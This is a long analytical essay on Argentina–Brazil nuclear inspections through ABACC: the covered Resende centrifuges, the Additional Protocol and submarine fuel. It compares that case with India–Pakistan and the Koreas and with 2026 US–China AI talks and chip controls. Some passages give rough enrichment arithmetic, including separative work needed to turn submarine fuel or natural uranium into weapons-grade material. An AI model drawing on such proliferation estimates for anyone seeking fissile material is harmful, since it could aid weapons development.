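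ABACC also develops its own techniques. In 2024 its inspectors began routinely using one in which alumina pellets absorb a sample of uranium hexafluoride. The sample becomes a solid, which is safer to send to a laboratory.

ABACC counts the material it monitors in "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb. The total was 4,655 at the end of 2024 and 4,780 a year later. These figures show how much material ABACC has to account for, but much of it is probably plutonium inside spent reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive and can't be used in a weapon until someone reprocesses it.

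ABACC's Secretariat concluded in 2024 that neither country had broken its commitments. ABACC was judging its own members, and its inspectors could in principle have missed something. The conclusion is more convincing because the IAEA takes its own measurements and each country has had three decades to complain about the other.

### Covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a new plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium for its power reactors. The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) ran the plant, and the navy supplied the centrifuges. When IAEA inspectors visited, panels hid the centrifuges. Brazilian officials said they were protecting a Brazilian design, reportedly one that used magnetic bearings to hold the spinning rotor with very little friction.

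Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil had another reason for the panels, which was to hide parts copied from European designs. The panels alone could not confirm or rule this out. American officials also worried about the precedent, because Iran was arguing with the IAEA over its own enrichment programme and could demand any concession Brazil received.

The IAEA could check whether anyone was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level without knowing how the bearings worked. Inspectors can do much of this through their usual weighing, measuring and swabbing, without seeing the rotors.

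Seeing the machines would have helped with a different problem, checking the plant's capacity. The plant in the earlier example of the presidential visits declares enough capacity to make one tonne of reactor fuel a year. If its hidden centrifuges were twice as powerful as declared, the owner could process the declared uranium and use the spare capacity to make about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. The declared accounts would still balance. However, the owner would need to bring in about six tonnes of unrecorded natural uranium, connect it to the cascade, and take out the product and nearly six tonnes of waste. Inspectors who can see the pipes, and who may arrive without warning, have a fair chance of catching this even if they never see a centrifuge.

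Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement along these lines in November 2004, after inspectors tried out an arrangement at the plant in October. The centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around them. INB formally opened the plant in 2006.

Resende is a clear case of managed access, inspection rules that let the host hide secrets while the inspector still answers the agreed question. Brazil kept its rotors hidden, and the IAEA could still track the uranium. The inspectors gave up independently estimating the machines' capacity, which made unannounced inspections more important. Brazil received 15 of ABACC's 17 unannounced inspections in 2024.

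Managed access also worked here because both sides could say exactly what the inspectors were looking for. Inspectors could measure the uranium's weight and enrichment level outside the panels. If they had needed to determine whether the centrifuges were an original Brazilian design, no arrangement of panels could have satisfied them while keeping the design secret.

The dispute did no lasting damage. In December 2025, ABACC held a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA (ABACC, 2025). They trained partly at Resende, with help from INB and the navy's technology centre.

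### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA found it harder to persuade the two countries to let it look for undeclared plants. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, it drew up the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts a protocol must report its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also ask to visit places that do not appear in the nuclear accounts, often at a day's notice.

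Brazil has been the firmer opponent. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, echoing Brazilian diplomats' complaints about discrimination since the 1960s. The navy objects on more practical grounds, because a protocol could bring inspectors to the workshops that make its centrifuges. Argentina has generally seemed more willing to sign but reluctant to do so without Brazil.

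Defenders of the present system argue, reasonably, that two sets of inspectors already check every declared plant, one of them from a neighbour with every reason to be suspicious. But this does not answer the concern about undeclared plants that led to the protocol. Argentina may hear things about Brazil that the IAEA would not, but it has no general right to investigate them. The protocol also allows managed access, so the fear of exposing industrial secrets is more a reason to negotiate carefully over particular sites than to refuse altogether.

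Brazil and Argentina won an exception in June 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, was tightening its rules on the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group wanted buyers to have an Additional Protocol, but NTI records that it recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative. The group's guidelines allow a regional accounting system "pending" a protocol, which suggests a temporary substitute, but they set no deadline. The exception removed one of the main commercial reasons for the two countries to sign an Additional Protocol.

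Neither country had signed a protocol by the middle of 2025. The Quadripartite Agreement remains the working framework. ABACC hosted the 24th meeting of the agreement's Liaison Committee, with both governments and the IAEA, in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear submarine raises a problem that the negotiators foresaw in 1991. Inspectors cannot board a submarine on patrol to count its fuel, and navies keep their reactor designs secret. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement therefore lets a country use safeguarded material for propulsion under "special procedures". The country must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, what it is doing and make clear that the material will not go into weapons. The agreement leaves the procedures to later negotiation.

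The navy plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, well below weapons grade, but this offers less protection than it might seem. Suppose a reactor core held 500 kg of uranium at 19 per cent (the real figure is secret). If someone removed the uranium, turned it back into gas and enriched it to 90 per cent, leaving waste enriched to 5 per cent, the result would be about 82 kg, enough for roughly three bombs. This would take about 800 separative work units, or eight weeks at the small plant in the Resende example, which has a capacity of 5,300 units a year. Starting from natural uranium, the same plant would need a year to make enough for one bomb.

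The IAEA will therefore want to know how much uranium goes into the submarine's core and to confirm that the same amount comes out, minus what the reactor has burned. The navy will want to hide the fuel's shape and composition. As at Resende, the two sides might agree on measurements at the boundary, for example by sealing the core in front of inspectors and weighing or scanning its container. But inspectors could return to Resende whenever they liked, while a submarine might carry its fuel out of their reach for months at a time, and the core could stay in the reactor for years.

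Brazilian diplomats were studying these problems before the talks began. Böhlke's book is based on a thesis he submitted to the foreign ministry in December 2020, in which he tried to anticipate the political and legal difficulties. A year later Brazil told the IAEA that it wanted to begin discussions on the special procedures, according to IAEA (2024), a progress report by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, visited ABACC in June 2024 and said that its importance would only grow as the submarine programme advanced.

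Brazil has to go through ABACC, whose staff is half Argentine, before it can move fuel into a submarine, so Argentina should at least know when this happens and how much fuel is involved. Other neighbours of a naval power have no such arrangement. Argentina cannot veto the submarine, because both countries agreed at Guadalajara that propulsion is a peaceful use.

The negotiators have had more time than they expected. In 2009 Brazil told both agencies that it would have a prototype reactor by 2014 and an operational nuclear submarine by 2021. It missed both dates, and the submarine is now unlikely to enter service before the 2030s.

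## Why the sequence held, and what happened when others tried it

Argentina and Brazil have kept their mutual inspections going for more than thirty years, through hyperinflation, the fall of a Brazilian president, and the dispute over the covered centrifuges at Resende. Scholars have credited civilian rule, friendship between presidents, lack of money, shared resentment of the NPT, and pressure from the United States. None of these explanations fits all the dates, but most help explain at least one step.

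### Generals, civilians and the starting date

Argentina and Brazil began cooperating under generals, who settled the dam dispute in 1979 and signed the first nuclear agreement in 1980. Democracy therefore cannot explain how the cooperation began, although one school of thought holds that elected governments cooperate more easily with each other because they have to bargain with interest groups and answer to public opinion.

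*Whig History, Periodization, and International Cooperation in the Southern Cone* (2014) warns that a scholar's theory of why countries cooperate can affect when the scholar thinks cooperation began. A scholar who starts in 1985 finds two new civilian presidents, while one who starts in 1990 finds two free-market reformers. *False Start on the Road to Mercosur* dates the first rapprochement between Argentina and Brazil to 1979–80, before any of these presidents took office.

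The generals had their own reasons for easing the rivalry. Argentina almost went to war with Chile in 1978, and Zaccato, in *Un arduo camino a la cooperación*, cites minutes of the Argentine junta on the danger of facing conflicts on two fronts. Oscar Camilión, then Argentina's ambassador to Brazil, later wrote that as the Chilean front grew more complicated, Argentina had to keep the Brazilian one from doing the same. Resende-Santos, in *The Origins of Security Cooperation in the Southern Cone*, also traces the move to cooperation to strategic pressures, combined with pressures inside the armed forces. Darnton, in *Rivalry and Alliance Politics in Cold War Latin America*, argues that bureaucratic interests had done more than mistrust to keep such rivalries going. General Leônidas's talk of a bomb may have been a bid for army funding, which would fit Darnton's argument.

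Fear of a second front cannot explain the later steps, because Argentina and Chile made peace in 1984. By then civilian rule was helping to expand the cooperation that the generals had started. Spektor notes that by 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. On Zaccato's index of nuclear cooperation, the average score rises from 2.8 in 1967–79 to 5 under Alfonsín and Sarney. The index seems to give credit for agreements and presidential meetings, so it partly measures diplomatic activity, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

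### The presidents' friendship

Mallea and colleagues conclude that Alfonsín and Sarney came to trust each other and that this helped at tense moments. The two men had no common language and were in touch only occasionally, so their trust depended on a few meetings.

Goodwill between presidents had failed to bring about nuclear cooperation before. In 1961 Arturo Frondizi of Argentina and Jânio Quadros of Brazil met at Uruguaiana, on the border, and discussed working together on nuclear research. Zaccato finds that nothing came of the talks because neither the foreign ministries nor the nuclear commissions were pressing for an agreement, and because the United States was still sharing its technology freely. Both presidents were out of office within a year.

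The former officials who met in 2012 thought personalities had mattered in 1985. Tancredo Neves, who died before he could take office, was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney was, and they doubted that cooperation would have gone as far or as fast under him. But *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999) reports that Neves and Alfonsín had promised to work towards mutual inspections, and that Sarney then did not support the idea. If so, Sarney was friendlier to Argentina but more reluctant about inspections, which mattered most.

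The two presidents who had become friends had both left office by the time their countries agreed to inspect each other. Carasales writes that the policy had "solid roots" that did not depend on a few individuals. It rested partly on friendships between officials below the presidents. Carlos Castro Madero, who headed Argentina's nuclear commission under the generals, knew his Brazilian counterpart Hervásio Carvalho well from meetings of the IAEA's board, and Roberto Ornstein thought this had helped to produce the agreements of 1980. Specialists like these tend to stay in their field when presidents leave.

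### Money

Both governments were short of money throughout the 1980s. One economic explanation is that a declining Argentina had to come to terms with a rising Brazil. Zaccato's figures give this some support. The Brazilian economy was about a quarter larger than the Argentine one in 1967 and more than three times as large in 1979, and cooperation grew as the gap widened. Mallea and colleagues object that the Brazilian generals felt weak too, with inflation rising, foreign debt soaring and their control of the country slipping.

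Poverty explains why both nuclear programmes stayed small. By itself it does not explain why the governments accepted inspectors, because a government that runs out of money can stop building without letting anyone in. Carasales links the lack of money to the inspections by pointing out that officials had often justified new nuclear spending by the need to keep up with the neighbour. A president who wanted to cut the budget therefore had good reason to end the competition first.

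Economic motives mattered most in 1990. Menem and Collor had both won elections on promises to bring down inflation, and they wanted foreign investors, who were wary of unexplained enrichment plants. Some officials at Doyle's workshop thought later events had proved this reasoning right, since trade between the two countries grew from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998, but the common market probably caused most of that growth.

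### Resentment of the treaty and pressure from Washington

Argentina and Brazil had opposed the NPT together since the 1960s. Ornstein recalled that their delegations worked almost as one in the negotiations on the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Zaccato counted how often the two countries voted the same way on nuclear resolutions in the UN General Assembly, and how often each voted with the United States.

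| Period | Argentina with Brazil | Argentina with US | Brazil with US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–66 | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| 1967–79 | 80% | 43% | 44% |
| 1979–83 | 78% | 12% | 16% |
| 1983–85 | 78% | 13% | 17% |
| 1985–89 | 78% | 8% | 17% |
| 1990s | 70% | 32% | 25% |

The first column hardly changes. The two countries agreed about as often when they were rivals as when their presidents were touring each other's plants, so a common outlook cannot have been enough. Between 1967 and 1979 their officials tried four times to draft a nuclear agreement and failed each time. Argentine diplomats were withholding an agreement to gain leverage in the dam dispute, and Brazil's President Ernesto Geisel wanted the dispute settled first.

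The other two columns fall steeply, and Zaccato infers that American pressure pushed the two countries together to protect their programmes, the opposite of what Washington intended. This explanation fits the years around 1980 well, but it fits poorly for 1990 and 1991, when the two countries took their largest steps while moving back towards the United States. She argues that their motive for cooperating had changed, from defending their nuclear independence under Alfonsín and Sarney to making their countries look respectable under Menem and Collor.

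Doyle's report summarises a 1998 workshop at which former officials from all three countries discussed what American policy had achieved. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, co-hosted the workshop to look for lessons it could use elsewhere. Most participants nevertheless said the United States had little direct influence. Export controls slowed some projects, and American diplomacy kept key components from the Ezeiza reprocessing plant, but these efforts also damaged relations and made both governments more determined to build their own technology. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, draws a similar conclusion in its summary of a study by the historian John Redick, and adds that the promise of investment and advanced technology encouraged people inside both countries who wanted policy to change.

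The United States also could not get access by asking. When Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador responsible for non-proliferation, asked to see Pilcaniyeu and the reprocessing plant, the Argentines offered to show him a physics institute and a research reactor instead.

American help was more useful than American pressure. Many Argentine and Brazilian specialists had taken safeguards courses in the United States before ABACC existed, so they already used the same methods and vocabulary. Participants in Doyle's workshop thought the inspections could not have begun so quickly otherwise.

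The causes of cooperation therefore seem to have changed over time. The end of the dam dispute and Argentina's troubles elsewhere made the 1980 agreement possible, two presidents continued the progress from 1985 to 1988, and the need for foreign money and technology led both countries to accept inspectors.

### A nuclear rivalry that may never have existed

The University of Birmingham, Nicholas Wheeler's university, concluded from the 2012 oral history project that Argentina and Brazil had "a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear rivalry". On that view, all these explanations rest on a mistake, because there was no nuclear rivalry to end.

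Spektor reached a similar conclusion. He found no evidence that Brazil held back its own programme for fear of how Argentina would respond, and he writes that Brazilian leaders did not consider Argentine progress threatening enough to need a targeted response. Argentine officials practised what he calls "strategic patience". They kept proposing closer cooperation and were able to accept slow answers because they were not very afraid. The finding also fits an older complaint by Argentine and Brazilian scholars that accounts of the relationship overemphasised conflict, as Gardini (2006) reports in *Making Sense of Rapprochement between Argentina and Brazil, 1979-1982*.

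The project's own publications do not all support this. The Wilson Center's page for the book describes Alfonsín and Sarney as taking "a leap of faith" that averted a competitive spiral, which implies that the two countries had some fear of each other. The witnesses also had reasons to remember the period as calm. At the time, American intelligence thought that both countries had strong incentives to build a bomb, and Brazil sped up its enrichment work after Argentina's announcement in 1983. The most reasonable reading is that each side wanted to keep up with the other and worried about where this might lead, but neither expected the other to have a bomb soon.

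Some worry remains despite the inspections. According to a 2009 American diplomatic cable that Spektor cites, Argentine officials were asked what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapon. They said Argentina would show its nuclear capability without building a bomb, perhaps with a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

If fear was low from the start, the case is less impressive as an example of peacemaking. The visits would not have had to persuade anyone who expected an attack, and a government that learned little from touring its rival's plant would have been taking little risk. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the same steps would calm two countries that expect the worst of each other. It is better evidence for acting early. Argentina and Brazil set up their checks while both programmes were small and neither military depended on a bomb, so the checks were already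 in place when Brazil later enriched uranium on a larger scale.

Cooperation may also have helped keep fear low. The two nuclear commissions had been exchanging specialists since 1977, before either country had enriched any uranium, and people who knew their counterparts had less reason to suspect them of secretly building a bomb.

### Did the visits lead to the inspections?

Several participants in Doyle's workshop believed that the visits of 1986 to 1988 gradually broke down suspicion and gave the later system a solid political foundation. The report calls these visits "mutual inspections", which makes the path to ABACC look shorter than it was.

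The order of events counts against a strong version of this claim. Argentina proposed mutual guarantees in 1985, two years before Sarney saw Pilcaniyeu, so it did not need a tour to want them. Brazil was the country that had to change its mind, but Sarney took part in three presidential visits, one of them as host, without accepting inspectors. The agreement on common accounts came two years after the last of these visits. Collor, who made that agreement, had not been on any of the tours, and he and Menem were thinking largely of foreign suppliers and lenders.

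There is little sign that the visits caused the decision to accept inspectors, but they made it easier to carry out. The Permanent Committee, which the presidents created at Aramar, later drafted the accounting rules. By 1990 the navy had also shown its centrifuges to Argentines and suffered no harm, which must have made it harder for anyone in Brasília to argue that inspection would be a disaster. Even without the visits, Collor would probably have wanted an agreement, but his officials would have needed longer to write one.

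### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a general theory of how rivals can reduce tension. He was writing about the Cold War, and he called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government publicly announces a series of small conciliatory steps and explains their purpose. It carries out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. It invites a response but lets the rival choose the form, and it always keeps enough force to defend itself. If the rival responds well, the next steps can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first government answers that move and then returns to its plan.

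Osgood's supporters often cite June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. But the superpowers had come close to war over Cuba the previous autumn and had been negotiating about tests for years, so they may have been ready to sign anyway.

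Argentina's behaviour after 1983 looks much like GRIT. It warned Brazil before announcing its enrichment plant, invited Sarney to visit the plant without demanding a return invitation, and kept making offers when Brazil was slow to respond.

The main objection to Osgood's method is that any step safe enough to take alone is also easy to fake. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is honest. An honest rival would certainly offer a tour of its plant, but a cheat with a second, hidden plant might offer one 80 per cent of the time. After the tour, the chance that the rival is honest is

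**0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56**

so the government has learned very little. Four more tours would hardly help, because the hidden plant makes all of them equally safe to offer. If a cheat would admit inspectors with wide rights only 10 per cent of the time, a rival that admits them is honest with a probability of about 91 per cent.

How much a government already trusts its neighbour also matters. A government that is 90 per cent sure of its neighbour becomes only 92 per cent sure after a tour, and Argentina and Brazil may have started roughly there. Small steps are welcome between such neighbours, but a suspicious rival needs larger ones, which are the hardest to take first.

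### Wheeler's trust between enemies

Wheeler, who helped run the 2012 project, starts from this difficulty in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). He argues that a suspicious leader can always find a hostile explanation for a gesture, but that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that changes how they interpret each other's later actions. His best example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. For Argentina and Brazil, he and his colleagues point to Alfonsín's decision to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney at their first meeting, and to the fact that neither government made an issue of the Cachimbo story.

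This theory runs into trouble when a trustworthy leader is not in control. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, rode a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and Wheeler believes that real trust developed between them. Within months Indian troops found that Pakistani soldiers had occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, and the two countries fought a small war. People still dispute how much Sharif knew about the operation. Doyle's report came out that October and recommended strong American support for "bus diplomacy". In the same month Pervez Musharraf, the general behind the Kargil operation, overthrew Sharif.

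Sarney had a milder version of the same problem, if his story that the military ignored his order to close Cachimbo is true. Inspectors are useful partly because they do not rely on a president knowing what his officers are doing.

### India and Pakistan

Carasales considered whether other rivals, including India and Pakistan and the two Koreas, could copy Argentina and Brazil. He was cautious because Argentina and Brazil had been competitors but never really enemies. Their only war ended in 1828, and they had settled a bitter border dispute by arbitration. Most participants in Doyle's workshop also doubted that the lessons would transfer.

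India and Pakistan did manage one of the same steps. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of these sites, with the latitude and longitude of each, so that both sides know what to avoid. The thirty-fifth exchange went ahead in January 2026, less than eight months after the two countries had fought each other with missiles and drones.

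This is an impressive record for such hostile neighbours, but the lists have never led to a visit or an inspection. The two countries do not have to state what a plant makes or how much material it holds, and neither may check the other's list. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. In 1998 both tested nuclear weapons. They have since agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and of accidents involving nuclear weapons, which makes war by mistake less likely but does not open the plants to the other side.

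Argentina and Brazil exchanged lists so that inspectors would have something to verify. The Indian and Pakistani lists only need to show pilots on each side where not to drop bombs, so they did not lead naturally to inspections. Pakistan had proposed mutual inspections in 1979, but India refused, largely because an agreement with Pakistan would not have addressed China's nuclear weapons. Once India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, inspectors could no longer confirm that neither country had them.

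### The two Koreas

North and South Korea began with a sweeping promise rather than building up to one. Their joint declaration on denuclearisation, which took effect in February 1992, banned nuclear weapons. It also banned enrichment and reprocessing plants, which Argentina and Brazil never gave up. The declaration provided for mutual inspections at sites that one side chose and both agreed on, and a Joint Nuclear Control Commission was to work out the procedures.

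The commission met repeatedly from March 1992 and never agreed on inspections. South Korea wanted each side to carry out the same number of inspections, including some at short notice on military bases. North Korea rejected the short-notice inspections and wanted access to the American bases in the South, to confirm that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons. By early 1993 the talks had collapsed, and neither Korea ever inspected the other. North Korea blamed the collapse on the return of a large American and South Korean military exercise.

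Meanwhile North Korea had let in the IAEA. The agency's head, Hans Blix, toured the nuclear centre at Yongbyon in May 1992, and his hosts showed him a large unfinished reprocessing plant. Inspectors followed within weeks. North Korea had declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to inspect two sites that might hold the missing waste, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

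Better procedures might have kept the two Koreas talking for longer, and promising inspections before anyone had worked out how to do them was surely a mistake. But the tour and the first inspections went smoothly, and problems began when measurements contradicted North Korea's declaration. A government with something to hide can get through the early steps of a sequence like Argentina and Brazil's, but it has to stop once the checks can reveal what it is hiding.

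### Conditions for a sequence that lasts

Three pairs of countries are too few to prove which conditions are necessary, especially since the two failures differ from the South American case in so many ways at once. The evidence suggests these:

- The rivals have settled their worst political dispute. Argentina and Brazil failed to conclude a nuclear agreement until they had dealt with the dams, and India and Pakistan still have Kashmir.
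- Neither side has a weapon it means to keep or a stockpile it needs to hide. North Korea's undeclared plutonium would have defeated any inspection plan.
- The countries in the agreement are the ones that matter to each other's security. China was missing from any deal between India and Pakistan, and the Koreas had to argue about American bases.
- The people who run the plants can live with the result. Brazil's navy kept its centrifuges and its submarine, and by 1990 it wanted foreign technology more than it wanted secrecy.
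- Specialists work out the checks before leaders promise them in a treaty. The Permanent Committee had a draft ready in 1990, whereas the Korean commission started with a signed promise and no method.
- The rivals are building confidence in other fields too. Carasales warned that an attempt "based exclusively on the nuclear field will prove rather difficult" when everything else points to enmity. In July 1986, a year before the first presidential visit to an enrichment plant, Argentina and Brazil signed an act of economic integration that came with protocols on nearly thirty subjects. He did allow that modest nuclear progress could improve the climate for cooperation elsewhere.

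## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By the American account, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has publicly proposed letting the other's officials into its chip plants, data centres or AI laboratories.

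### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's trip to Beijing was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS suggests that Xi promoted this phrase partly to prolong the trade war truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls.

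China also announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The United States had made no matching announcement by June, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026).

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames their staffing, saying the diplomats and White House aides involved had neither technical expertise in the leading models nor authority over them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a different problem, in which American technical experts faced Chinese political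 and foreign policy officials.

This time the two governments made the dialogue part of their trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, held the first session in New York a few days before the September summit. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI that is always under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concludes that Trump's public posture and his officials' diplomacy were not fully consistent.

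### Two names for one dialogue

The White House announced the results on the night of 25–26 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese terms below come from *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next.

| | American wording | Chinese wording, translated |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US artificial intelligence dialogue |
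| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| The warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term, "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". The difference would matter if an "SI incident" meant a failure of only the most capable systems, while an "AI-related incident" could involve any drone or chatbot. Neither government has published a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would trigger a warning or what it would contain. In mid-November the public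 still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even a well-designed channel would depend on the sender's honesty. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, American officials would have to rely on what Beijing chose to tell them, because they could not examine the model. Chinese officials would be in the same position after an American accident. In 1986, Argentina and Brazil made a similar promise to notify each other of nuclear accidents, while their enrichment plants were still closed to each other.

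The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking, its spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

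The summit also produced agreements outside AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, a two-month extension of the trade truce, and continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods.

### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to set up the alert channel in the next round and "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

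Trump and Xi met nine days later. According to the official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account uses the phrase "super intelligence" only in its summary of Trump's remarks and doesn't mention military decisions.

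That part comes from Bessent, who described it on the business channel CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should start without a human, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably satisfy the second.

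By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Lima statement on nuclear weapons covered less but was firmer, because both governments put it in writing. Neither promise is easy to check from outside, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program launched it.

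The two governments have made nothing public to suggest that they have discussed access to sites in the dialogue. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised verification in September, when he told the UN Security Council that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. Chinese specialists have mostly asked for less. One, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Asia Society thinks a set of narrow confidence-building measures could emerge, but that this would take at least one or two years.

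An exchange of testing methods may be the item most likely to lead to inspections later, since joint work on safeguards techniques helped Argentina and Brazil move toward theirs. But Bessent spoke of testing AI models, which requires quite different skills from counting chips at a fab.

### Tighter chip controls in the same weeks

American chip policy was moving in China's favour at the start of the year. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. The May summit produced no new export controls, as the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted. In September Xi's main requests included looser controls, according to Roytburg.

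In November the US government tightened its chip export controls instead of loosening them. On the 16th, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The new rule took effect on the 19th, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Caixin reported that by the 24th the government had also put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist.

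The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the summit. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

Bessent saw no conflict between these measures and the dialogue. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few while they tried to develop their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind.

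This gives Beijing a good reason to keep American officials out of its fabs. The United States is China's supplier as well as its rival, so an official who saw which machines a Chinese chipmaker was struggling to replace could help Washington choose its next restriction. Brazilian engineers at Pilcaniyeu had no such power over Argentina, because the export restrictions on both countries came from elsewhere, mainly the United States.

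Americans also worry about access. In November Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after the *New York Times* reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to him of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. Even so, few American politicians would have wanted to propose a Chinese visit to a chip plant that month.

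### Checking what Chinese importers do with American goods

American officials have nevertheless had access to Chinese sites before. The Commerce Department checks whether foreign buyers of controlled goods use them as they promised. In April 2004 it agreed with China's Ministry of Commerce on procedures for these checks. American officers could visit a Chinese importer before the department approved a licence, or after delivery to see where the goods were and how they were used. The Chinese ministry arranged each visit and sent its own officials along.

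By the standards of the South American case, this access fell between a tour and an inspection by right. The officers came with a specific question and could compare the answer with the licence, but they could not choose the day or arrive unannounced. Chinese officials got no right to visit American plants, but Chinese companies got American technology.

In 2007 the Commerce Department offered to let selected Chinese companies import certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. The first companies to join included two chipmakers, SMIC and Hua Hong NEC. Chinese fabs therefore accepted American reviewers in principle almost twenty years ago, in return for easier access to equipment they wanted.

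The 2004 arrangement let the Chinese ministry stop a check simply by not scheduling it. Few checks took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a deadline of 60 days. If a foreign government prevented a check for that long, the department would put the company on a list that restricted its imports, and after another 60 days it could move the company to a much harsher list. The Chinese ministry began arranging checks again, and that December the department took more than twenty Chinese companies off the first list.

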